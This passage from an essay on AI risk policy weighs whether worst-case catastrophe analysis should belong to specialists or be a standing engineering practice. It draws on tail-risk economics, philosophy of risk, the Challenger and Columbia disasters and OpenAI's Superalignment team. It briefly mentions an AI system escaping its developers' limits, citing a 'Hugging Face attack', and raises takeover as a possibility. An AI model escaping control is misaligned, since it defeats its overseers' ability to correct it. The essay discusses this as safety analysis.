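From this formula you can work out what share of the expected loss comes from the worst events. Let *q* be the fraction of events to count as the worst, such as 0.01 for the worst 1 percent. They are the events with losses above x = m × q^(−1/a). If you add up all losses above that point, each weighted by its probability, and divide by the total, you get

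share = q^((a − 1) / a)

The formula needs *a* to be greater than 1, because otherwise the expected loss is infinite. It gives these results:

| Exponent *a* | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |

Suppose a developer studies only the common failures of its models and ignores the worst one in a hundred. It has covered 95 percent of the expected loss if the exponent *a* is 3, but only just over half if *a* is 1.2. The developer may not be able to tell which is true from its experience so far. With an exponent of 1.2, the average loss is six times the minimum, but about 88 percent of events cause less than the average loss. A company could therefore record dozens of small accidents and underestimate the average loss.

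Nobody knows the value of *a* for AI, or whether a Pareto curve fits AI accidents at all. There is no record of AI catastrophes to fit it to, and the number of deaths can't exceed the number of people. The table shows that much depends on the shape of the tail, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend half its safety budget on extreme cases or a twentieth.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

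The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about the tail, the range of unlikely and extreme outcomes, is itself a reason to worry. People estimate probabilities from past cases, which include few extreme events. Even if outcomes really follow a thin-tailed bell curve, people who estimate its width from a limited number of cases must allow for the chance that it is much wider than it looks, and this makes the tails of their forecast fat.

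Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Far out in the tail, the harm then grows so quickly that the shrinking probabilities can't offset it. The expected harm is therefore infinite, and so is the calculated value of setting aside a little more for the future. He called this the dismal theorem because ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer here.

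Weitzman had to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation to get a finite answer, and the answer depended heavily on that value. With one choice of numbers, society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life.

He listed pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as other disasters that his theorem might cover. He thought climate change was the most pressing, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. He also objected to the habit of treating a probability as zero because it is small and imprecise.

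In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) argued that Weitzman's assumptions were much too strong. If a total loss is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, even one in 10 to the millionth power, which people plainly wouldn't do. Nordhaus proposed treating a total loss as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also pointed out that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extraordinarily averse to risk.

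Nordhaus then examined data on real economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. But his estimates of the Pareto exponent varied from about 4.2 for all the economic disasters in his sample to about 2.4 for the most extreme ones, with a wide margin of error. If 6,543 observations of economic decline leave that much doubt, a handful of AI incidents will not be enough to determine the exponent for AI.

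Nordhaus also offers a practical test of whether very unlikely events affect a decision. Suppose officials write a building code for the worst earthquake they expect in a century, and it bans building within 100 metres of a fault. They repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, then ten thousand. If the distance stays close to 100 metres, they can stop. If it becomes 200, then 400, then 1,000, the rare earthquakes determine the rule. An AI developer could do the same with its safety plan, adding less and less likely scenarios until the plan stops changing.

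Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about his simple basic ideas than about the technicalities. The argument for studying AI catastrophes needs only two of those ideas, that limited experience leaves the probability of extreme outcomes uncertain and that rounding an uncertain probability down to zero is arbitrary. Neither requires believing in infinite losses. Nordhaus accepted both and ended by calling for careful attention to tail events. He gave "robotic enslavement" as one of his exotic examples.

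### When a possibility is only a possibility

Saying that nobody can rule the disaster out is the weakest defence of the premise that its probability isn't negligible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument. He was writing about nanotechnology. Critics feared it might produce self-replicating machines that would replace the human race, while enthusiasts thought it might cure major diseases. Each side noticed the uncertainty in the other's predictions and played down the uncertainty in its own.

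Hansson accepts some such arguments. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. However, anyone can invent possibilities without end, and almost any action might in theory start a chain of events that leads to war, so Hansson proposes two tests.

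One way to answer an argument based on a merely possible catastrophe is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. If someone argues that companies should not build advanced AI because it could cause extinction, a critic can reply that it might also prevent extinction, perhaps by helping to stop a pandemic. Unless somebody can show that one outcome is more plausible than the other, the mere possibility of extinction is no argument against building AI. It is still a reason to study the question, because that is how people would find out which outcome is more plausible.

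The other test is whether the harm could happen just as easily without the technology. The claim that AI could increase inequality does badly on this test, because most useful inventions could do the same. The fear that an AI system might escape its developer's control does much better, because that can't happen until someone builds such a system. The fear that a model might help a terrorist make a weapon falls in between. Terrorists can already learn from textbooks, so the analyst has to explain what the model adds.

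Hansson later made the tests part of a longer procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011). The analyst first searches deliberately for possibilities that point in different directions, then checks them against science, which may refute some or make them more specific. After applying the two tests, the analyst asks how serious the remaining possibilities are. Danger signs include novelty, effects with no limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems. Finally, the analyst looks for a decision that people could defend in hindsight.

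Some AI scenarios are no longer only hypothetical. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' limits, but the claim that such an escape would lead to mass death needs separate evidence.

### Pascal's mugging

Even when there is some evidence, multiplying tiny probabilities by huge harms can lead to absurd results. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Suppose an unarmed man stops you in the street, demands ten dollars, and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousand deaths, so by this arithmetic you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, he can name a bigger number.

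The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this kind of worry in Conn's interviews. He imagined a disaster with a 0.000001 percent chance of affecting everyone in the world. If it killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80 deaths, more than for many everyday dangers. Lin feared that the large numbers would "break the math" and mislead anyone who relied on them.

Several replies work best together. Hansson's search for an opposite effect deals with the mugger, because there is no reason to think he is more likely to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse than if you pay. Nordhaus's limit on how bad a loss can be also helps, because it stops the mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely. If only people alive today count, the limit is about 8 billion deaths. Including people who might live in the future makes the limit much higher and the problem harder again.

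Price also replies that any practical use of his rule has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and a mugger has none. He also thinks the objection has little to do with AI at present, because worried researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the risk above 10 percent. But most people would study a one-in-ten chance of almost anything serious without a special rule about low bars, so the slogan matters only to people who think the real probability is very small.

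Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a rational person should allow for mistakes by experts. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the true figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance rises to about one in 100,000. The expected loss goes from 8 deaths to about 80,000, almost all of it from the chance that the expert is mistaken. The argument is weakened by the fact that the 1 percent is also a guess, but it shows that a very low estimate is reassuring only if there are very good grounds for it.

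### Can attention help?

A risk can be large and still not be worth studying. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid so big that no policy could stop it. Such an asteroid should have no effect on what governments do, however terrible the impact would be. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly told Conn he thought people should give each AI risk as much attention as would be useful, rather than follow a proposed principle that efforts to reduce risks should match their expected impact. That can mean giving more attention to a smaller risk if people can make more progress on it.

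According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal assessments of new technologies and of environmental impact have rarely given decision-makers the advance warning they were meant to provide. They have often become paperwork or shifted to easier questions. Worst-case analysis of AI could fail in the same ways.

These objections apply less to the first few people who study a risk than to a large programme. Somebody has to examine an asteroid's path before anyone can say that nothing will stop it. Similarly, a company that has never looked for the worst failures of its models can't know that looking is useless. If a few competent people search for several years and find nothing that anyone could act on, the company would have good reason to cut back.

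### Is attention cheap?

Suppose a team of ten analysts costs $5 million a year. If it works to prevent a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage, the lower limit in California's law, it pays for itself only by reducing the disaster's yearly probability by at least half a percentage point, which is a lot to ask. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of one in 200,000 is enough. Studying extreme catastrophes is therefore cheap relative to what it might save, as long as it has some effect, but this isn't true for every harm that the law calls catastrophic.

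Assigning people to the team also takes them away from other work. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that speculative scenarios in the ethics of brain science have taken up attention that could have gone to the treatment and care of patients. Weld applauded research on the dangers of very advanced AI but worried that it was distracting people from harms likely to come much sooner. Price answers that people can care about both and that anyone who regulates AI will have to deal with both, though he admits that time and money are limited. Moving ten people is a small loss for a company with thousands of employees, but it may be a large one if no one else there understands how the model fails.

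Bruce Schneier has the most hostile view of the whole exercise. He is the security expert who praised the habit of noticing how one might steal from a shop, but Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, complains about people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He has four main objections:

- They count the risks of a decision and forget its benefits.
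- They expect the person proposing something to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
- They can justify any policy or its opposite, because both sides can tell a frightening story.
- They concentrate on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

Much of this doesn't apply to the argument from expected loss, in which people multiply a harm by its probability instead of assuming that it will happen. Schneier's objection about proof is more relevant. Price says that the case for setting aside the risk from AI must meet an exceedingly high standard. This is less than proof that disaster is impossible, but it may be just as hard to meet in practice, because nobody can show that a new technology has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. Schneier's objection would be strong if failing to meet the standard meant that nobody could release a model, but the standard does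 little harm if failing means that a few people go on studying the risk.

Precautions can create risks of their own. When ash from an Icelandic volcano spread over Europe in 2010, planes that flew through it might have crashed, but grounding them might have kept organs from reaching transplant patients in time. Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle on these grounds. Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a strict rule against taking risks would forbid doing nothing as well as doing something. If a company delays a medical AI system, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived, and if a careful company stops work, a careless one may get ahead. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about climate change, asking how its fat tail compares with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

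Sunstein's objection applies mainly to the precautions people take after studying a risk. Study has some dangers, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help someone misuse it, but analysts can keep such details secret. Delaying or banning a model can cost billions of dollars and perhaps lead to deaths. So even if studying a risk takes few resources and does little harm, people need a separate argument for giving analysts the power to stop a release.

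### Someone, but who and how many?

The argument from expected loss is strong enough to show that someone should study how AI could cause a catastrophe. It requires only that the danger be more than a bare possibility and that a small amount of study have some chance of reducing it. People with very different estimates of the danger can accept both premises. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Conn that the risk was certainly not zero and people should be serious about it, but added "not everybody, but the subcommunity should". Someone who wanted every engineer to take part could accept the same premises.

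How many people should do this work depends on how much each additional person would achieve, which none of the premises covers. Suppose ten analysts cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Their work is worth $5 billion a year. Another hundred analysts, costing $50 million, might lower the chance only to 0.49 percent, which would still be worth $100 million. If they lowered it only to 0.499 percent, their work would be worth $10 million, less than it cost. Nobody has figures like these for AI, and we can't work them out from the size of the disaster.

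The premises don't establish who should take responsibility either. Price assigned it for a separate reason. He thought in 2024 that the institutions needed to judge AI's risks did not yet exist, and that responsibility therefore fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals.

Douglas offers a better reason to involve the people who do the technical work. In a study of dioxin published in 1978, researchers examined slides of rat livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many of the rats had cancer. Each judgement about a doubtful slide made dioxin look slightly more or less dangerous, but officials who read only the final figures could not see those judgements. Douglas concludes that scientists can't leave it entirely to others to consider the consequences of error.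 An AI engineer who decides that a strange test result is a bug makes a similar judgement, which an outside analyst may never see. This argument against leaving the work to specialists is stronger if engineers make many such judgements and would make them better after thinking about disasters.

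## The case for leaving it to a few specialists

People who want to leave worst-case analysis to specialists argue that the first few people to study a problem usually learn most of what there is to learn, and that an engineer who spends her time imagining disasters leaves other work undone. They can still accept that engineers make judgements no outsider sees. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris concludes that it is probably worth "some people's time" to prevent his hundred unlikely failures. He doesn't say how many people, but philosophers of science have a way to approach that question.

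### How a community should divide its work

The division of cognitive labour is the problem of how a group of researchers should spread themselves over rival lines of inquiry. Kitcher (1990) introduces it in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with an example from chemistry. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. By 1804 they had abandoned it for Antoine Lavoisier's new theory. Kitcher imagines that a single experiment in 1787 shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If all the chemists are rational, they all change sides at once. Each has made a sensible choice, but nobody is left to work on a theory that still has almost an even chance of being right.

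Kitcher thinks a minority can be worth keeping even when the evidence is more heavily against its view. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston about as stubbornly and was wrong. Kitcher thinks both sciences benefited from having such people.

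The same reasoning allows an AI researcher who expects no catastrophe to want a few colleagues to study one.

Kitcher also worked out how many people to assign. Suppose *N* researchers can use either of two methods to solve a problem. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few people raise the chance most, and each later one adds less. If method 1 is the more promising, the best number of people to put on it is

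n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm. The community should use both methods only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A large workforce, quick returns and a small difference in promise all favour dividing the work.

Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, so he could add their chances of success. The same algebra works for two separate problems whose values can be added, such as ordinary AI failures and tail outcomes.

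Imagine a hundred researchers who can study either. Learning everything useful about ordinary failures would be worth 95 units, and learning everything useful about tail outcomes would be worth 5. As before, *n* people capture a share 1 − e^(−kn) of the value of whatever they study. If *n* of the hundred study the tail, the total value is

V = 95(1 − e^(−k(100 − n))) + 5(1 − e^(−kn))

The best split is the one where an extra person would add the same amount on either side. Setting the two amounts equal gives

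n = 50 − ln(19) / 2k

When *k* is 0.05, *n* is 20.6, so about 21 people should study the tail. When *k* is 0.02, *n* is negative, so nobody should study it.

When k is 0.05, 14 people are enough to capture half the value of a problem. With 99 people already on ordinary failures, there is almost nothing left to learn about them, so the hundredth would add only 0.03 units, while the first person on the tail would add 0.24. When k is 0.02, capturing half the value takes 35 people. The hundredth person on ordinary failures would then still add 0.26 units, compared with only 0.10 for the first person on the tail.

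Changing the value of the tail changes the answer too.

| Share of the total value in the tail | People on the tail if k = 0.05 | People on the tail if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 0 |
| 25% | 39 | 23 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

Nobody has measured *k* or these values for AI, so a company can't use the model to decide how many analysts to hire. The model does show how much the argument for a few specialists depends on its assumptions. Work on ordinary failures has diminishing returns, just as worst-case analysis does, and the faster those returns diminish, the more people the field can spare for worst cases. This weakens the common argument that diminishing returns are a reason to keep the group of specialists small.

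The value of the tail matters even more. In the Pareto examples of the last section, the worst 1 percent of events made up 5 percent of the expected loss with a thin tail and 46 percent with a fat one. If the value of studying those events is roughly proportional to their share of the loss, a thin tail justifies assigning between none and a fifth of the researchers to them, while a fat tail justifies assigning nearly half.

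The best number of researchers to put on the tail also depends on the size of the field. If the tail is worth 5 percent and k is 0.02, that number is zero in a field of 100 researchers and 26 in a field of 200. Even if "a couple of bright people" was the right number when few people worked on AI safety, it could be much too low for a larger field.

The model gives some support to the case for a small group. When k is 0.05, ten people working on worst cases achieve about three-quarters of the gain that 21 would. Having nobody is the big mistake, and a moderately understaffed team loses comparatively little of the gain.

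That changes if a team needs a critical mass. Kitcher considers a different curve, on which the first few people achieve little, progress speeds up as more join, and then it levels off. Suppose 30 people could do all the useful work on tail outcomes. On his curve, 15 people would do half of it, five would do about 7 percent, and two would do about 1 percent. A company that hired two analysts and learned nothing might conclude that there was nothing to find, when it had hired too few people.

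### Who will volunteer?

Kitcher also found that selfish researchers would sometimes divide themselves sensibly among methods without anyone telling them to. If everybody wants a prize and most people are using the same method, an ambitious scientist may do better with a less promising method that has fewer competitors. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argues that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever discovers something first steers researchers towards an efficient spread of projects when a second success would add little for society.

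This doesn't work for the hundred AI researchers. Suppose k is 0.05 and the people on each problem share the credit for its value equally. If all of them study ordinary failures, each gets 0.94 units. The first to switch to the tail would get 0.24, so nobody switches, even though the field would do best with 21 people there. Kitcher noticed that a community can get stuck like this and suggested that laboratory directors could help by moving several people at once. That would not help here, because each person on the tail gets even less credit when others join. Someone has to pay people to study the tail or reward them in some other way.

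Worst-case analysis is also harder to credit than work with measurable results, such as making a model faster. An analyst who removes a possible cause of catastrophe usually can't show that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

### Why the same people?

Even if the model's numbers were right, they would show only how much work to do. Twenty-one people working full time do about as much as a hundred people who each spend one day a week on it, so anyone who prefers the 21 specialists needs other reasons to concentrate the work.

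One reason to rely on a few specialists is the time that training takes. Suppose an analyst needs six months of study before she can usefully assess biological weapons. Training ten people then takes five person-years and training a hundred takes fifty, and most engineers would rarely use what they learned. This argument holds whether or not the talent is also rare, as Eliezer Yudkowsky believes it is.

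The need for secrecy is a stronger reason, at least for some subjects. To test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an analyst may have to write down which steps are hard and how to get around them. Suppose each reader has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking this information, carelessly or deliberately, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5 percent with ten readers and about 92 percent with 500. Similar worries led the United States to restrict access to data on the worst accidents that chemical plants could have.

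But secrecy also makes the analysis less useful. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a landscape where each location is an approach to researching a topic and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Some scientists ignored everyone else, "followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. A community of only followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other, and a community of only mavericks did far better than either. In mixed groups, the mavericks also made the followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon think a mixture is ideal for many subjects.

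The simulation is simple, and its scientists have little in common with a company's staff, but it suggests how a minority that looks in unusual places could help the majority. The followers benefited because they could see where the mavericks had been. If a company keeps its specialists' work secret, its other engineers can't build on it or notice its mistakes. A sensible compromise is to tell the engineers which safeguard failed without revealing the dangerous details. That may be possible when the details are a recipe for a biological weapon, but it is less practical when the flaw is in the training code, because the engineers need the details to fix it.

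Some people also make the weak argument that spending their days thinking about disaster is bad for people, so as few as possible should do it. Concentrating the work spares most employees but makes the strain worse for the specialists, who may have nothing else to think about. If strain were the main concern, a company could rotate people through the team.

Making worst-case analysis a standing practice would take engineers away from other work. If a company with 1,000 engineers asks each of them to spend two hours of a 40-hour week on it, that uses the equivalent of 50 full-time employees. The company also has to pay someone to read what they write, much of which may repeat the same few ideas. If it would otherwise have employed ten analysts, it is spending five times as many hours on worst cases, and the extra hours might achieve little.

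Price gives a reason to be careful with complaints about distraction, though. He warns that other parts of an organisation may resent the attention and money a safety team gets, or suffer from its recommendations, which would give them a motive to call its work a waste of time. He also worries about "inefficient specialisation" when separate groups handle the near-term and long-term dangers of AI.

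### Challenger

A small group of experts can be right and still fail to prevent a disaster. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings sealing the joint did not close properly in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried the evening before to stop the launch.

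According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA had classed the shuttle's booster seals since 1982 as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior officials above him who approved launches, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

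On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past some of the seals and left black soot in the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained to NASA by telephone that rubber hardens in the cold, and that using it to seal the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

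The evidence had gaps. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. He had been trying to get better data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, nevertheless recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

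George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. His NASA colleague Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that under such a rule the shuttle might have to wait until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty.

In that discussion Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Thiokol rejoined the call, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed,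 and no one spoke.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, they were trying to prove that the boosters would not work, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints held, so if he had proved that all of them would fail, he would have been wrong.

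The warning then went no further. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but he did not mention the argument over the seals, which he thought his own level of management had settled. The commission concluded that NASA would almost certainly not have launched if the people who made the final decision had known all the facts.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135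 times and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

The engineers didn't all agree, however. For the shuttle's main engines, which the commission did not blame for the accident, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
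| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The people who built the engines were much more optimistic than the independent engineer. Four estimates are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to rely only on a system's builders to judge how dangerous it is.

Feynman also explained how NASA had become used to the damaged seals. On one flight, gas had burned away a third of the radius of an O-ring. Tests had shown that a ring would seal until a cut was as deep as its radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The bridge was supposed to carry its load without cracking, so a crack means the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Each flight that came back safely made the damage look more acceptable, though nobody understood why it varied.

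Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' case for hours and still disagreed with it. Better communication would have put the question to Aldrich and Moore, who might have decided differently, but it would not have given the engineers any more power over their own managers. The lesson usually drawn from the accident is still about poor communication. The NASA history *Power to Explore* points out that journalists and academics have mostly relied on the commission's evidence and confirmed its explanation.

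Thiokol had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not launch against its advice, but the veto belonged to the company and its managers gave it up. Price thinks managers should not be able to overrule safety experts, just as hospital managers should not overrule senior doctors on critical care. Boisjoly was less strict, telling the commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then make their own decision, although he thought this one was wrong.

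Challenger does not fully support either side of the AI dispute. The warning came from engineers who had worked on the boosters, and a distant group of analysts might never have seen the soot. But NASA also had safety specialists, whose work the commission covered in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program", and nobody had thought to invite them to the call.

### An independent authority after Columbia

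NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

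In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed that NASA create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only ones able to waive them. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as abnormal, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs.

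Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint six times, and the managers of the shuttle programme could not have decided by themselves that foam strikes were normal. The board's proposal would have given specialists much more power than most people have in mind when they suggest leaving the analysis of AI catastrophes to a small group. The specialists would have worked inside NASA, where they could see the hardware, but outside the programme whose launches they could hold up.

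### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known attempt in AI to give the most extreme problem to a separate group lasted less than a year. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

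The team's job was to find solutions, so it did more than worst-case analysis. In December 2023 it published an experiment on how people might supervise a system more capable than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above the level of the model that trained it.

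Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and had found it harder and harder to do its research.

Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. The sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computer chips.

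OpenAI described the change differently, telling Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research to help the company reach its safety goals. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over its alignment work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI also still had a separate Preparedness team, which studied dangerous abilities in its models.

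Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model are more likely to know how it behaves, and can suggest changes before the design is fixed. But they may lose a separate budget and a leader whose only job is to argue for their work. OpenAI did not publish how much compute the team had used or how much alignment research received afterwards, so outsiders could not check whether the work had shrunk or just moved.

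The promise was also vague enough that a company could break it for years before anyone could prove it. It referred to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would buy later. It did not say how much the team would get each year, who would decide when another project wanted the same chips, or what would happen if the company fell short.

### What a specialist group needs

A specialist group studying an AI developer's model needs access to it before release, with and without its safeguards, along with the training records and enough compute to run experiments. The group also needs to know which requirements were waived, because six waived launch constraints are more informative than one readiness certificate. The specialists should be able to question the engineers directly, since some of the most important knowledge may never be written down.

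Giving specialists both independence and access is harder. An outside institute can publish a conclusion the company dislikes, but the company may limit what the institute sees. An internal team sees more but depends on managers who want to release the product. The Columbia board tried to solve this by keeping the specialists inside the organisation but taking control of their budget away from the programme they judged. An AI company could have its board of directors set the team's budget and compute, and require a public explanation before anyone cuts either or closes the team.

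Finally, someone with the power to delay a launch has to answer the group. A rule could still let the chief executive go ahead against the specialists' advice, as Boisjoly would have accepted, provided she reads the objection in their own words and gives her reasons in writing. The rule should also settle beforehand who has to prove what. If a company has tested a model only on tasks that last an hour and plans to let it work alone for a week, the people who want the release should have to show that the longer run is safe. Otherwise the specialists could end up like Thiokol's engineers, trying to prove that a system will fail in conditions nobody has tested.

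## The case for making it a standing practice

Thiokol's engineers did not argue against launching Challenger until the night before. Supporters of a standing practice want AI companies to routinely collect what their engineers know, well before anyone is alarmed enough to object.

A standing practice has four marks:

- It takes place at fixed points in a project.
- Named people are responsible for it.
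- The people who build the system take part.
- Its findings can change or stop the work.

Repeating worst-case analysis at fixed points matters because the analysis goes out of date. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about six months behind the best closed-weight models, which are available only through their developers. A company might correctly conclude in January that its safeguards are enough because nobody else has a model as good at hacking as its own. By July, someone may have published an equally good model with no working safeguards. If the company reviews its worst cases once a year, it could keep relying on the old conclusion until the following January.

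If reviews are scheduled in advance, nobody has to argue for them. When they happen only on request, the person asking has to explain, usually close to a deadline, why this model is more worrying than the last. Sensible times for a review are before training, before staff use the model in their own work, before release, and whenever the model gets new tools or permission to work longer without supervision.

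A risk without a named owner can go unmanaged. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists several ways risks could go unmanaged at an AI company. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, or a diffuse risk may belong to nobody. Someone may also be formally responsible but lack the time, information or expertise to act.

The builders should take part because they know things that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. In a premortem, a team assumes its project has failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* retells an example from Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the exercise. A team was writing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would run badly on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had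 a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

Findings also need to influence the work. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that were each spending a year making a game. Early in the year, each team held a premortem, naming an average of 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 remedies. The reasons included that the game was too complex, yet few of the teams then simplified their games. An AI team could likewise agree that its model needs more testing and still release it on the original date. To prevent this, a company can decide early, before anyone is impatient for a release, which findings will delay it.

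A small specialist team could have three of these marks. It could meet on a schedule, have a named head and have the power to delay a release, much like the independent authority that the Columbia board proposed for NASA. So the failures that these three marks prevent are reasons to make worst-case analysis regular and binding, but they don't show that more people should do it. The argument for involving ordinary engineers depends on how much they know that specialists would miss, and on whether a company can get them to say it.

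### Preoccupation with failure

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes five habits of these organisations. The first is "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small failure as a sign that something larger may be wrong, managers encourage them to report mistakes, and everyone distrusts a long run of success.

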